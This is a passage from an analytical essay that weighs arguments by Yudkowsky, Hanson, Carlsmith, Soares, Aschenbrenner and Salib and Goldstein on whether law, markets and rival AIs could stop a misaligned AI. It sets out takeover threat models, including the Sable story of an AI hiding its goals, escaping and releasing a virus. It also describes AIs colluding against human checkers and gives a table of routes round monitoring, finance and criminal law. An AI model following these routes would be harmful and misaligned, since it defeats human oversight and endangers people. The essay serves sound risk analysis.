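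Yudkowsky's best-known example, which Bostrom borrowed, shows how little an AI might need to start acting outside law and markets. The AI works out which proteins would do a particular job, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials it sends back. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week. Many DNA suppliers now screen their orders, but they mostly look for sequences from known pathogens, and the AI's sequences would be new. Like Bostrom, he expects a superintelligence to find another route if this one is closed.

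An AI slightly better than its makers couldn't do this, so Yudkowsky's argument also requires the AI to improve quickly. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each neutron produced on average 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could cross a similar threshold and go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little warning. But nobody has measured the equivalent number for AI, as Fermi could for his reactor.

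### The debate with Hanson

Robin Hanson challenged this picture in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff. They disagreed less about how fast growth would be than about whether it would be *local*, meaning that one project would shoot ahead while everyone else stood nearly still. Hanson doubted that it would be local, though he thought machine intelligence might one day make the world economy double in weeks.

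Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon overtake the rest of the economy. He argued that investors should be sceptical, because such mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who ran a laboratory on the explicit plan of building tools that would help it build better tools. Its inventions changed computing, but the laboratory didn't take over even the computer industry. Hanson thought capability comes mostly from a huge number of small pieces of useful knowledge, which firms buy, sell and copy, so a project that cut itself off from others would fall behind.

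Yudkowsky answered with the example of human evolution, in which fairly small changes to the brain took our ancestors from stone tools to spacecraft, and chimpanzees could not trade for the improvement. If one AI's insights were equally hard to transfer to other designs, Hanson's market in improvements would not form in time.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from scratch, and within days it was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that one simple, general method could surpass centuries of accumulated human skill. Hanson thought a board game was weak evidence about the wider economy. Language models support each of them on a different point. General learning methods have far outperformed Cyc, a project Hanson had defended that entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and this supports Yudkowsky. But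 no company has kept a long lead, and every generation of models has needed chips, money and data from the rest of the economy, so Hanson has been closer to right so far on whether progress is local.

An economist writing for Econlib (2016) went through a list of Yudkowsky's premises and accepted that an AI would make no open move until it was likely to win. But he rejected rapid gains and large differences in capability, because he thought Hanson had won the debate. He added that he'd be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities well before then, so he was probably too sceptical about the pace of progress. He could still be right that no single AI will become far more capable than all the others.

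### The argument in its later form

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gives a numbered list of reasons for pessimism. In item 1, he argues that human ability and learning speed do not set an upper limit for AI. His example is AlphaZero, which surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. In item 2, he argues that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and a reasonable channel for influencing the world, such as an internet connection, would not find it difficult to reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

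In item 36, Yudkowsky explains why the defenders couldn't prepare. If you showed someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. Human minds are also poorly understood, so he expects a superintelligence to manipulate its operators in ways they wouldn't recognise even if they saw the plan.

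These items contain a real argument, which covers law, markets and rival humans together. Its weak point is the word "sufficiently". If it means "enough to overpower everyone", item 2 is true by definition, just as an AI with all of Bostrom's superpowers wins by definition. If it means "somewhat more than the best human experts", Yudkowsky needs evidence that this advantage is enough to overpower everyone, and the examples from Go don't provide it.

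The usual comparison is with chess, where a beginner can't say how an engine will beat him but can be confident that it will. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and an engine that starts with too few can lose to a strong human. A newly misaligned AI would start with a very large handicap, since it would own no factories, have no legal identity, and depend on electricity that people control. Nobody knows how much extra intelligence it would need to overcome a handicap of that size.

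Yudkowsky concedes in the same item that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Some external checks, such as cutting the power to a data centre, are also fairly simple, but others, such as persuading a committee to cut it, depend on the human weaknesses he has in mind. His argument is therefore stronger against checks that rely on somebody's judgement than against physical limits on what the AI can reach.

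#### What the institutions do in the story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. It's easy to predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, but hopeless to predict where each molecule will go. They think it's similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. They still tell a story of how it could happen, while warning that the real events would be different.

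In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable and runs it overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on difficult mathematical problems. Sable works out that it could pursue its goals better outside the company's control, and hides this. Galvanic sells access to Sable, and Sable gets a copy of itself out. It obtains money and computing power, and pays or manipulates people to work for it. Eventually it arranges the release of a virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer. The survivors depend on treatments that only AI can design quickly enough, so they give it more computers. Robots take over the work of people who have died, and eventually Sable no longer needs humans.

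The institutions in this story work much as they do now. Galvanic tests and monitors Sable but misses what matters. Its customers give Sable access to their systems because it is useful. The people who rent it computers or handle its money don't know what it is, and governments respond to the epidemic instead of its cause. No AI of comparable strength gets in the way. Each failure is believable on its own, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose all of them, and another writer could have had a bank investigator notice Sable in the second month. The story shows that these checks could fail together without anyone being especially foolish, but the claim that they would fail rests on the size of the capability gap between Sable and everyone else.

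The gap also depends on what the world is like when such a system arrives. If AIs about as good as human experts have been at work for several years, the bank's investigator has one too. Yudkowsky has answered this kind of objection by comparing AI development to raising a dragon. He argues that however slowly the dragon grows, a city's experience with it while it is young and harmless may not carry over to the adult that can burn the city down, and that having a hundred dragons with a hundred owners doesn't remove the difficulty. This is a fair point about taming dragons, but it doesn't show that a hundred of them would fail to keep one another in check. To show that, he needs the argument that AIs would make agreements with one another.

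### Agreements that leave humans out

Two items in *AGI Ruin* make this argument. In item 34, Yudkowsky writes that humans can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for instance because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, the natural outcome would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

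In item 35, Yudkowsky argues that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about what that code probably is. At that point, any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave like a single agent. Suppose people ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to check the designs. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any agent that lets its designs through, provided the checker can verify the commitment. Or the designer can hide in its design a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs, which the checker would be able to see but a human wouldn't.

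#### How two programs can trust each other

The prisoner's dilemma shows how reading code could make such deals possible. The first number in each cell of this table is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3. If each player instead submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves, the simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies then cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a defector. But two programs that work the same way will defect against each other if their code differs by a single character.

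Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, described a more robust program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself. Let X be "both programs cooperate". The reasoning then goes:

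1. Suppose X is provable. Then it is provable of each program that it cooperates.
2. Each program cooperates if it is provable that the other does, so both cooperate, and X is true.
3. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove "if X is provable, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove X.

Given enough time to search, each program finds the proof and cooperates. As long as the proof system is sound, the program can't be cheated, because it never cooperates without a proof. A human has no code for it to read, so it finds no proof and defects.

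#### What the mechanism assumes

To get from these small programs to twenty superintelligences and an excluded humanity, Yudkowsky needs at least three assumptions.

- *Readable code.* Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can prove much about what they will do. A superintelligence might manage it, or might settle for a high probability. It would also have to know that the code it was reading was the code actually running, and not a decoy.
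- *Credible commitment.* An AI that keeps its side of the bargain today could rewrite itself tomorrow, when the humans are gone and it has more to gain by cheating. Building a joint successor with the terms built in would help, but the parties then have to trust the construction.
- *Gains from excluding humans.* AIs that can cooperate with each other don't automatically benefit from robbing a third party. If twenty AIs and humanity each held an equal share of the world's resources, taking the human share would raise each AI's holding by only 5 per cent, and a struggle that destroyed one twenty-first of everything would cancel the gain. If humanity held half and the AIs split the rest, they could double their holdings.

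The last assumption looks reasonable for the near future, when humans will own nearly everything. The other two are much harder to assess. OpenAI's agents cooperated in their attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but they all came from one developer, so this doesn't show that AIs with different goals would cooperate.

Yudkowsky also says that the scheme fails only after AIs reach a certain level. Below that level, one AI might still expose another's hidden objectives or defend a network against it. Even above it, the lack of proof that humans are trustworthy is a reason to distrust them only if nothing else can support trust. People can't get such proof about one another either, but they manage with reputation, repeated dealings, deposits and courts. Yudkowsky's argument works only if these are unavailable between humans and AIs, or not worth the trouble.

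### Why the same authors want a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect law to restrain a superintelligence once it exists, but they end their book by asking for an international treaty to prevent anyone from building one. They would forbid anyone to hold more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would ban research into more powerful or efficient AI methods. If a country refused to comply, they want other countries to be ready to sabotage or bomb its data centres, even at some risk of war.

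This is consistent because the treaty restrains developers, who have offices and bank accounts, fear punishment, and get their chips from a small number of factories. None of this helps restrain an AI that is already more capable than the police.

In item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that people can't simply decide not to build such systems, because chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving. He expected that two years after the leading developer was able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Restraint by one company or one country would therefore delay the danger only briefly. He has also said that a few governments together couldn't stop everyone else unless they were willing to go to war over it. This is why the proposed treaty has to cover everyone and is backed by force.

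It also explains the ban on research. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a limit set a hundred times below the danger level would last less than seven years. Inspectors would find it far harder to police ideas that make the same chips twice as useful than to count chips.

### The objection from law

Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether robots and people will share a law. He said that someone choosing a country to move to would want useful work, good things to buy, and little risk of robbery or murder. They wouldn't look for a place where people were weak and stupid, or choose by reading surveys of the residents' values. He thought the same applied to choosing which immigrants to admit. If robots get what they want by trading for it, he argued, it doesn't matter very much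 what they want.

Hanson divides the future into two periods. At first, robots aren't vastly more capable than people, and the two can work together profitably. Later, people have few skills to offer, like someone choosing a country to retire to, and mainly need robots that respect property. Hanson hopes the robots will use the same law among themselves as they use with us, so that people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world that they no longer run.

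Hanson's objection applies more to the argument from agreement than to the argument from capability. He assumes that many robots will need law for their own purposes and will find it easier to keep humans under it than to exclude them. If the robots can act as a single agent, as Yudkowsky expects, they don't need that law.

#### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a version of the objection from law that could work even with a single AI. They start from current law, under which a company owns the AI it makes and can delete or retrain it at will. The company would usually want to do so, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to move first. They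 model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000. Legal penalties don't help, since the AI already expects to be shut down.

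A right not to be deleted might help a little. In the paper's example, humans could then make an AI work mostly for them, leaving it with 1,500 and themselves with 3,500, and neither side would want to change course. But if a successful lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this would fail, because humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient and would be left with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. Humans could also withdraw the right whenever it became burdensome.

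Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much like those that companies have. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. An ordinary sale like this is small enough for a court to enforce. They don't suggest that humans and AIs sign a contract not to fight, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to sue in. In their model, each sale gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 rounds each has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

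The paper leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and says that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, trade that goes on forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when the loss per round is below 0.06 per cent. That allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year if there is one trade a day, but only 0.7 per cent if there is one a month. The discount has to include any chance that the arrangement ends, such as a new government repealing the AI's rights. Larger trades would make the condition easier to meet, and the paper says its numbers are only schematic, but there are plausible cases in which no number of rounds is enough.

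Even without discounting, attack doesn't disappear as an option. Salib and Goldstein note that the new game is a *stag hunt*, in which it's best to cooperate if the other side will and to attack if it won't. With their numbers, and a total gain from trade of V, trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will trade is above

1,000 / (V − 4,000).

At V = 5,001 the AI would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that the humans would trade. At 6,000 it would need to be only 50 per cent sure, and at 14,000, 10 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade. This is perhaps the most persuasive part of their case, because it means law could help even when it can't force anyone to comply.

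They limit their claim to what they call moderate-power AIs, which have some chance of beating humanity but would risk a good deal by trying. If an AI is strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, they write, "We are dead either way." They agree with Yudkowsky on this. They also recognise that an AI might use its earnings to become that powerful, so they would combine the rights with duties, such as a duty not to improve its own abilities without human oversight. The penalty would depend on how much the breach helped the AI to escape control, since a breach might cause no immediate harm.

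### When humans have little left to trade

The obvious reply to both proposals is that an agent will obey the law only while it stands to lose more than it gains by breaking it, which is the same expected-value condition that applies to a takeover. The hardest test for the proposals is a world in which AIs do nearly every job better than people. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, thinks this may take centuries, but expects almost all the money paid for work to go to robots or their owners once it happens.

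Salib and Goldstein answer that trade can survive even this. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to look after its computers, even if its robots were better at the job, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

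Whether an AI does better by employing people than by seizing their resources depends on what it is short of. If it lacks chips, human workers don't compete with it, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it lacks energy, feeding and heating its workers uses energy it wants for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a more capable AI would have fewer such shortages, because it could, for example, help to build fusion reactors. But an AI that could always use more energy might remain short of it however many reactors it built.

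Suppose, then, that people have nothing to sell and live on what they own. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war destroyed only 1 per cent, war would be worth about 98 per cent to it, and it would keep the peace only if humans held less than about 2 per cent. In a rich enough world, that share could still provide the comfortable retirement Hanson has in mind. But the share humans could keep falls as the AI's chances improve, and nothing in the calculation stops it from reaching zero.

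Hanson could also argue that AIs that rob humans will trust one another less. Salib and Goldstein mention a relevant historical case, the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent money to the victims couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with Portugal at all. Robbing one group did damage everyone's trade, as Hanson would predict, but the Inquisition kept doing it for a long time.

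Most workers expect to grow old, which also helps protect pensioners. Humanity might lack this protection, since AIs wouldn't expect to become human. They might expect to become obsolete, though, which would give them some reason to support a rule that protects the property of the less capable. This seems to be the best argument available to Hanson. Yudkowsky can reply that an ageing AI would protect itself by making a verified agreement with its successors, which needn't cover humans. Hanson's hope that the law will hold is therefore reasonable unless AIs have something better than law to use among themselves, in which case people with nothing to trade would depend on the AIs' goodwill, which a misaligned AI may not have.

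### Verdict on the three checks

Yudkowsky argues, rather than assumes, that rival AIs would fail to protect humans, and he explains why more fully than any other risk author. Critics can examine the mechanism he proposes, which is agreement among the AIs. It remains unproven for real systems, and the argument covers little of the period before AIs can verify one another's commitments.

Yudkowsky argues that before a superintelligence exists, voluntary restraint and national rules are too weak to hold developers back, but he thinks an enforced treaty could work. Once one exists, he argues, law would fail against it, as would all other human opposition, because the AI's capability is superior. That argument works only if the capability gap is large enough, and in item 2 he stipulates such a gap by speaking of "sufficiently" high powers.

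Yudkowsky argues, fairly briefly, that market competition will bring several developers to the danger point within a couple of years of each other. He mostly assumes, without saying so, that suppliers, banks and cloud companies will keep serving the AI once it has escaped, as they do in the story of Sable.

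## Carlsmith: the failure of checks as a premise with a probability

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both rely on the AIs being far more capable than the people who might stop them. Carlsmith doesn't assume this. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he treats the claim that people fail to stop misaligned AIs as a separate premise, and thinks it is slightly more likely to be false than true.

### The six premises

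Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which are AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith estimates how likely it is that all of the following premises will be true by 2070, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

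| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
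| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He published the estimate of about 5 per cent in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the individual premises. A condensed version of the report appeared in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

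Premise 5 covers opposition to AIs that are already seeking power, but law and markets also lower the total through premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith puts premise 3 at only 40 per cent partly because regulation, liability and public backlash make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy. He mentions regulation and market pressure again under premise 4, noting that companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. If these pressures had no effect, and premises 3 and 4 rose to, say, 60 and 80 per cent, the total would be about 9.5 per cent with premise 5 unchanged.

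If only premise 5 changes, a credence of 10 per cent gives a total of about 1.3 per cent, and a credence of 90 per cent gives about 11.6 per cent. Even someone certain that nobody could stop the AIs at that stage would get less than 13 per cent, because Carlsmith gives an 86 per cent chance that things never get that far. Optimism about premise 5 can therefore change the total by a much larger factor than pessimism can.

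In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, estimated probabilities for the same premises. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith had to the first three, which concern whether developers would build such systems and find them hard to align, and put premise 3 at 58 per cent. But they put premise 4 at 25 per cent, premise 5 at 5 per cent and premise 6 at 40 per cent, and their overall estimate was 1 per cent. Their figure for premise 5, that the damage would grow into disempowerment, was an eighth of Carlsmith's.

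### Why anyone would release such a system

Carlsmith starts with the incentives for safety. If developers can't stop a cleaning robot from killing the customer's cat, they will struggle to sell it. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He concludes that companies won't intentionally deploy systems that are obviously misaligned. He worries more about systems that are very useful and do well in every test.

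Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines, plan military campaigns or win elections for their clients in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about being helpful, though, and would seize power if it got them more food. He thinks many people would use them anyway, especially in a pandemic or a war, and that those who refused would lose out to those who didn't. The chimpanzees wouldn't have to deceive anyone for this to happen.

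Developers take such risks partly because they don't bear most of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a system with a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If it expects to earn more than that, it gains by releasing the system. The threat of a lawsuit can't correct this unless the law also makes the company insure itself for far more than it owns. Carlsmith acknowledges that executives would have a personal reason for caution if a failure might kill them, but any single release may add very little to that risk.

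Competition makes this worse. A developer that wants another six months of testing may skip it to avoid losing its place, which gives its competitors a reason to cut their own testing. As more companies and countries become able to build these systems, it also becomes more likely that one of them is reckless or overconfident. Carlsmith often compares the problem to climate change, where emissions continued even though scientists agreed about the danger decades ago. One of the report's reviewers, an anonymous software engineer, thought the comparison misleading because far more people can emit carbon than can build an advanced AI. The objection is fair as long as the leading systems need enormous data centres, but Carlsmith expects the number of capable developers to grow unless someone actively prevents it.

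Carlsmith uses the drug industry as a counterexample to the claim that competition must lead to disaster. He contrasts game theory with "the concrete mess of social and political reality" and leaves open, as an empirical question, whether AI will turn out the same way. An important difference, which his own report supplies, is that a misaligned AI, unlike a drug, might behave well during a trial in order to win approval.

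Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, thought society was more likely to be too careful than too reckless. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he pointed out that regulators had suspended a Covid vaccine because of extremely rare side effects. No country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster, although he thought this could have brought a vaccine forward by more than six months and given the country that did it a huge competitive advantage. Carlsmith accepted that people are often cautious about new technology, but gave gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, as a counterexample. The vaccine case is good evidence that competition doesn't always overcome caution, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because vaccines needed a regulator's permission before anyone could sell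 them, and software usually doesn't.

### What a power-seeking AI would be up against

Carlsmith argues that once a misaligned system is in use, its success depends on the opposition as well as on its own abilities. By then the opposition will be better equipped than it was in 2021, because people will have AI tools for detecting intrusions and defending networks. He also warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable". An AI could outperform every individual scientist and still lose to a large, well-equipped organisation.

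He lists about a dozen things that could help an AI gain power. The table pairs some of them with checks that might keep an AI from getting them. He names some of these checks, and the others follow from his list.

| What the AI needs | What could stop it | How it might succeed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Monitoring by governments, banks, laboratories and data centres | It impersonates people, uses a shell company, or works where few people are watching |
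| Computing power | Cloud companies refuse it service, and a chip factory costs billions | It hacks into computers, or rents them in a market full of AI customers |
| Money | Banks freeze its accounts, and competitors win its customers | It steals, invests, sells something useful, or gains influence over rich people |
| Infrastructure | Owners keep people in charge of factories, weapons and power grids | Owners have already automated them for other reasons |
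| Human help | Criminal law deters accomplices | It pays, persuades, deceives or blackmails them |
| Coordination | Other AIs expose it or compete with it | Its copies share information better than any human organisation |

This list is more reassuring if an AI needs everything on it at once, because one reliable check is then enough to stop it. If the AI can replace each thing with another, every check has to hold. Carlsmith doesn't say which case is more realistic. Computing power seems hard to do without, since the AI has to run on something, but it can get money in many ways. He points out that some scientific work needs laboratories, staff and physical experiments, all of which take time and are difficult to hide.

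Timing matters most for infrastructure. An AI that escaped while people still drove the lorries and ran the power stations would need a lot of human cooperation. If companies had already automated those jobs, which they might do for good commercial reasons, the market would have removed that obstacle before any AI tried to get past it, and the same AI could do far more.

Carlsmith also says that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. It might not need secrecy if enough people supported or tolerated it. In that case banks and cloud companies would have a paying customer and no obvious reason to refuse it, and most existing law would protect the sale. He doesn't work out how an AI would get from a profitable business to permanent control over humanity, and governments would have the strongest reason to intervene at that step.

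### Many AIs and no ruler

Carlsmith thinks humanity could lose control of the world without any single AI taking it over. No one person or government rules the world today, and people compete constantly, but chimpanzees still have almost no say in what happens to them. Many misaligned AIs of similar strength could leave humans with just as little say.

Aschenbrenner disagrees with this part of the report more than with almost any other. He puts premise 5 at 20 per cent because he expects an APS system to appear in a multipolar world with many other capable AIs. He thinks society already consists of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. He considers China misaligned and probably power-seeking, and it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military, but it hasn't taken over the world. Amazon is also very powerful, and society still directs it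 more or less towards useful ends.

He also describes how people could fight back. Specialised AIs could defend networks against hacking. The American and Chinese militaries would each build AIs to oppose the other's, and he finds it hard to believe that all these AIs would fail in the same way and then work together. If a system began to take over, he suggests, the US Navy could block chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres.

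Carlsmith replied to these points in comments on the review. Suppose several powerful AIs each try to maximise clicks on a different website. None can defeat the others, but people can no longer compete with any of them. He expects humans to end up without power in that world too. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if a balance between the AIs leaves humans strong enough to look after their own interests.

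He sees two ways this could happen. People might learn to build aligned systems that are as capable as the misaligned ones, which would be excellent but might be too difficult. Or they might never manage that but keep enough other advantages, such as control of chips, better cybersecurity, existing armies and useful work from AIs they don't fully trust. Carlsmith thinks the second would mostly be a "temporary fix if it works at all", because the AIs would keep improving.

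This is a good answer to the comparison with Amazon. Rival companies protect Amazon's customers only because they want those customers' money, and voters can change the law. People with neither money nor votes would get much less protection from competition. But Aschenbrenner can fairly say that humans will start out with nearly all the money, weapons and chips, so it matters how quickly they lose them. A temporary fix could be enough if people used the time to solve alignment, and Carlsmith calls help from earlier, less dangerous AIs one of the main ways things could go well.

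Carlsmith and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether many AIs could go wrong together. Carlsmith separates three things this might mean: the AIs are all misaligned, they all deceive people, or they all collaborate. He considers the first quite likely, because if nobody in the world knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one builds a misaligned one. He expects a lot of deception in such a world but doesn't assume the AIs plan it together. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks humans and moderately powerful AIs would bargain and trade in complicated ways, with no united group of AIs opposing humans. He finds this somewhat comforting.

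Carlsmith doubts that ordering one misaligned AI to fight another would go as smoothly as Aschenbrenner expects. For the defending AI to win, its owners would have to give it more resources and freedom, which it might then use for its own ends. Missile strikes on data centres might also fail. Running an AI takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system might not need a data centre large enough to be an obvious target. It could hide, or governments might not agree in time that an attack was necessary.

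Aschenbrenner's optimism depended partly on timing. He gave only a 25 per cent chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, and thought they would arrive well after other very capable AIs, leaving people with plenty of tools and experience. Companies have since turned language models into agents that plan and act, so that gap may be shorter than he expected. A shorter gap would weaken his case that the defenders will be well prepared, but not his view that rivals restrain one another.

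#### Sharing power

Carlsmith allows that in multipolar worlds, people might also fail to remove a misaligned AI and settle for living with it. The AI might have hidden so many copies of itself that deleting them all would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that would make continued fighting ruinous. People might then agree to share power with it or confine its influence to a limited area.

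Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be "quite dire" by that point, and he doubts it would last. An AI with long-term goals that had taken power once and kept it would have reason to take more, and would keep getting opportunities to do so. Salib and Goldstein's peaceful bargain has the same weakness. If the humans' share shrank slowly enough, though, they would have years to find a better solution. Carlsmith says he doesn't analyse these cases in depth, so he gives a reason to worry about power-sharing but not much of an argument that it would fail.

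### Soares's opposite objection

Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, thought Carlsmith was far too optimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares gave premise 5 a probability of 95 per cent. His quick estimates for all six premises multiply to about 69 per cent, and he thought the true figure was higher.

Soares expects very few AIs to be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He thinks an AI mainly needs clever thinking to gain an overwhelming advantage, and that the effects of this thinking can appear suddenly. For example, an AI that has worked out 90 per cent of the design of a deadly microscopic machine can't do 90 per cent of the damage, but once it works out the rest, it may be able to kill everyone before anyone knows what is happening. There would then be no long struggle in which law,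 markets or rival AIs could gradually bring it under control.

Carlsmith replied that most technologies don't work like this. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He also conceded that when he tries to imagine how an AI could gain a decisive advantage, he keeps returning to molecular machines, engineered diseases and almost unlimited hacking. He finds it harder to tell a convincing story without these, such as one in which the AI wins by persuasion, economic success or seizing ordinary weapons. Soares thought the technologies on Carlsmith's list were easily enough to give an AI that advantage. But if defenders could secure a few specific things, such as computer networks and the laboratories that make DNA, the remaining routes to power would be the ones Carlsmith finds less convincing.

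Soares and Aschenbrenner disagree less about what a superintelligence could do than you would expect from their numbers. Aschenbrenner says that if somebody could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a garage, in a world like today's, "we are doomed". Soares expects something close enough to that, whereas Aschenbrenner expects everyone else's AIs to have improved as well, so that no system gets such a lead. So they disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress and how widely that progress will spread, which Bostrom's argument also depends on.

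Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how competently people will act. Soares expects the decisive period to be chaotic, with governments and companies knowingly deploying unsafe systems for fear that someone else will do it first. Carlsmith expects ordinary friction to slow deployment. He doubts, for example, that a military would hand its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it acquired. Bureaucracy and dislike of new technology could help prevent that even if hardly anyone was thinking about AI takeover.

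### Multiplying many premises

Soares also objects to the way Carlsmith reaches his total. He argues that people who want to seem reasonable tend to give uncertain claims a probability near one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6 per cent, and multiplying three gives 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between the two, so Soares suspects that the number of steps produced it. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

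Soares illustrates this with an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is easy and the research community is competent. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put humanity's chance of survival at only 22.5 per cent. These aren't Soares's own estimates, but they show that the same habit of choosing moderate probabilities can produce a very high estimate of doom if survival is the outcome that depends on several conditions.

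Carlsmith answered that some conclusions do need several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the argument about AI needs at least three steps: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail to cope. He also doubts that survival requires everything in Soares's chain. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still manage, for example. He seems right about this, so the chain gives too low a chance of survival.

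In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith cuts the argument to three premises, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. They multiply to about 4.6 per cent, slightly below the original total, so his estimate didn't rise when he used fewer steps. But this is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he had already spent a long time thinking about the six-step version.

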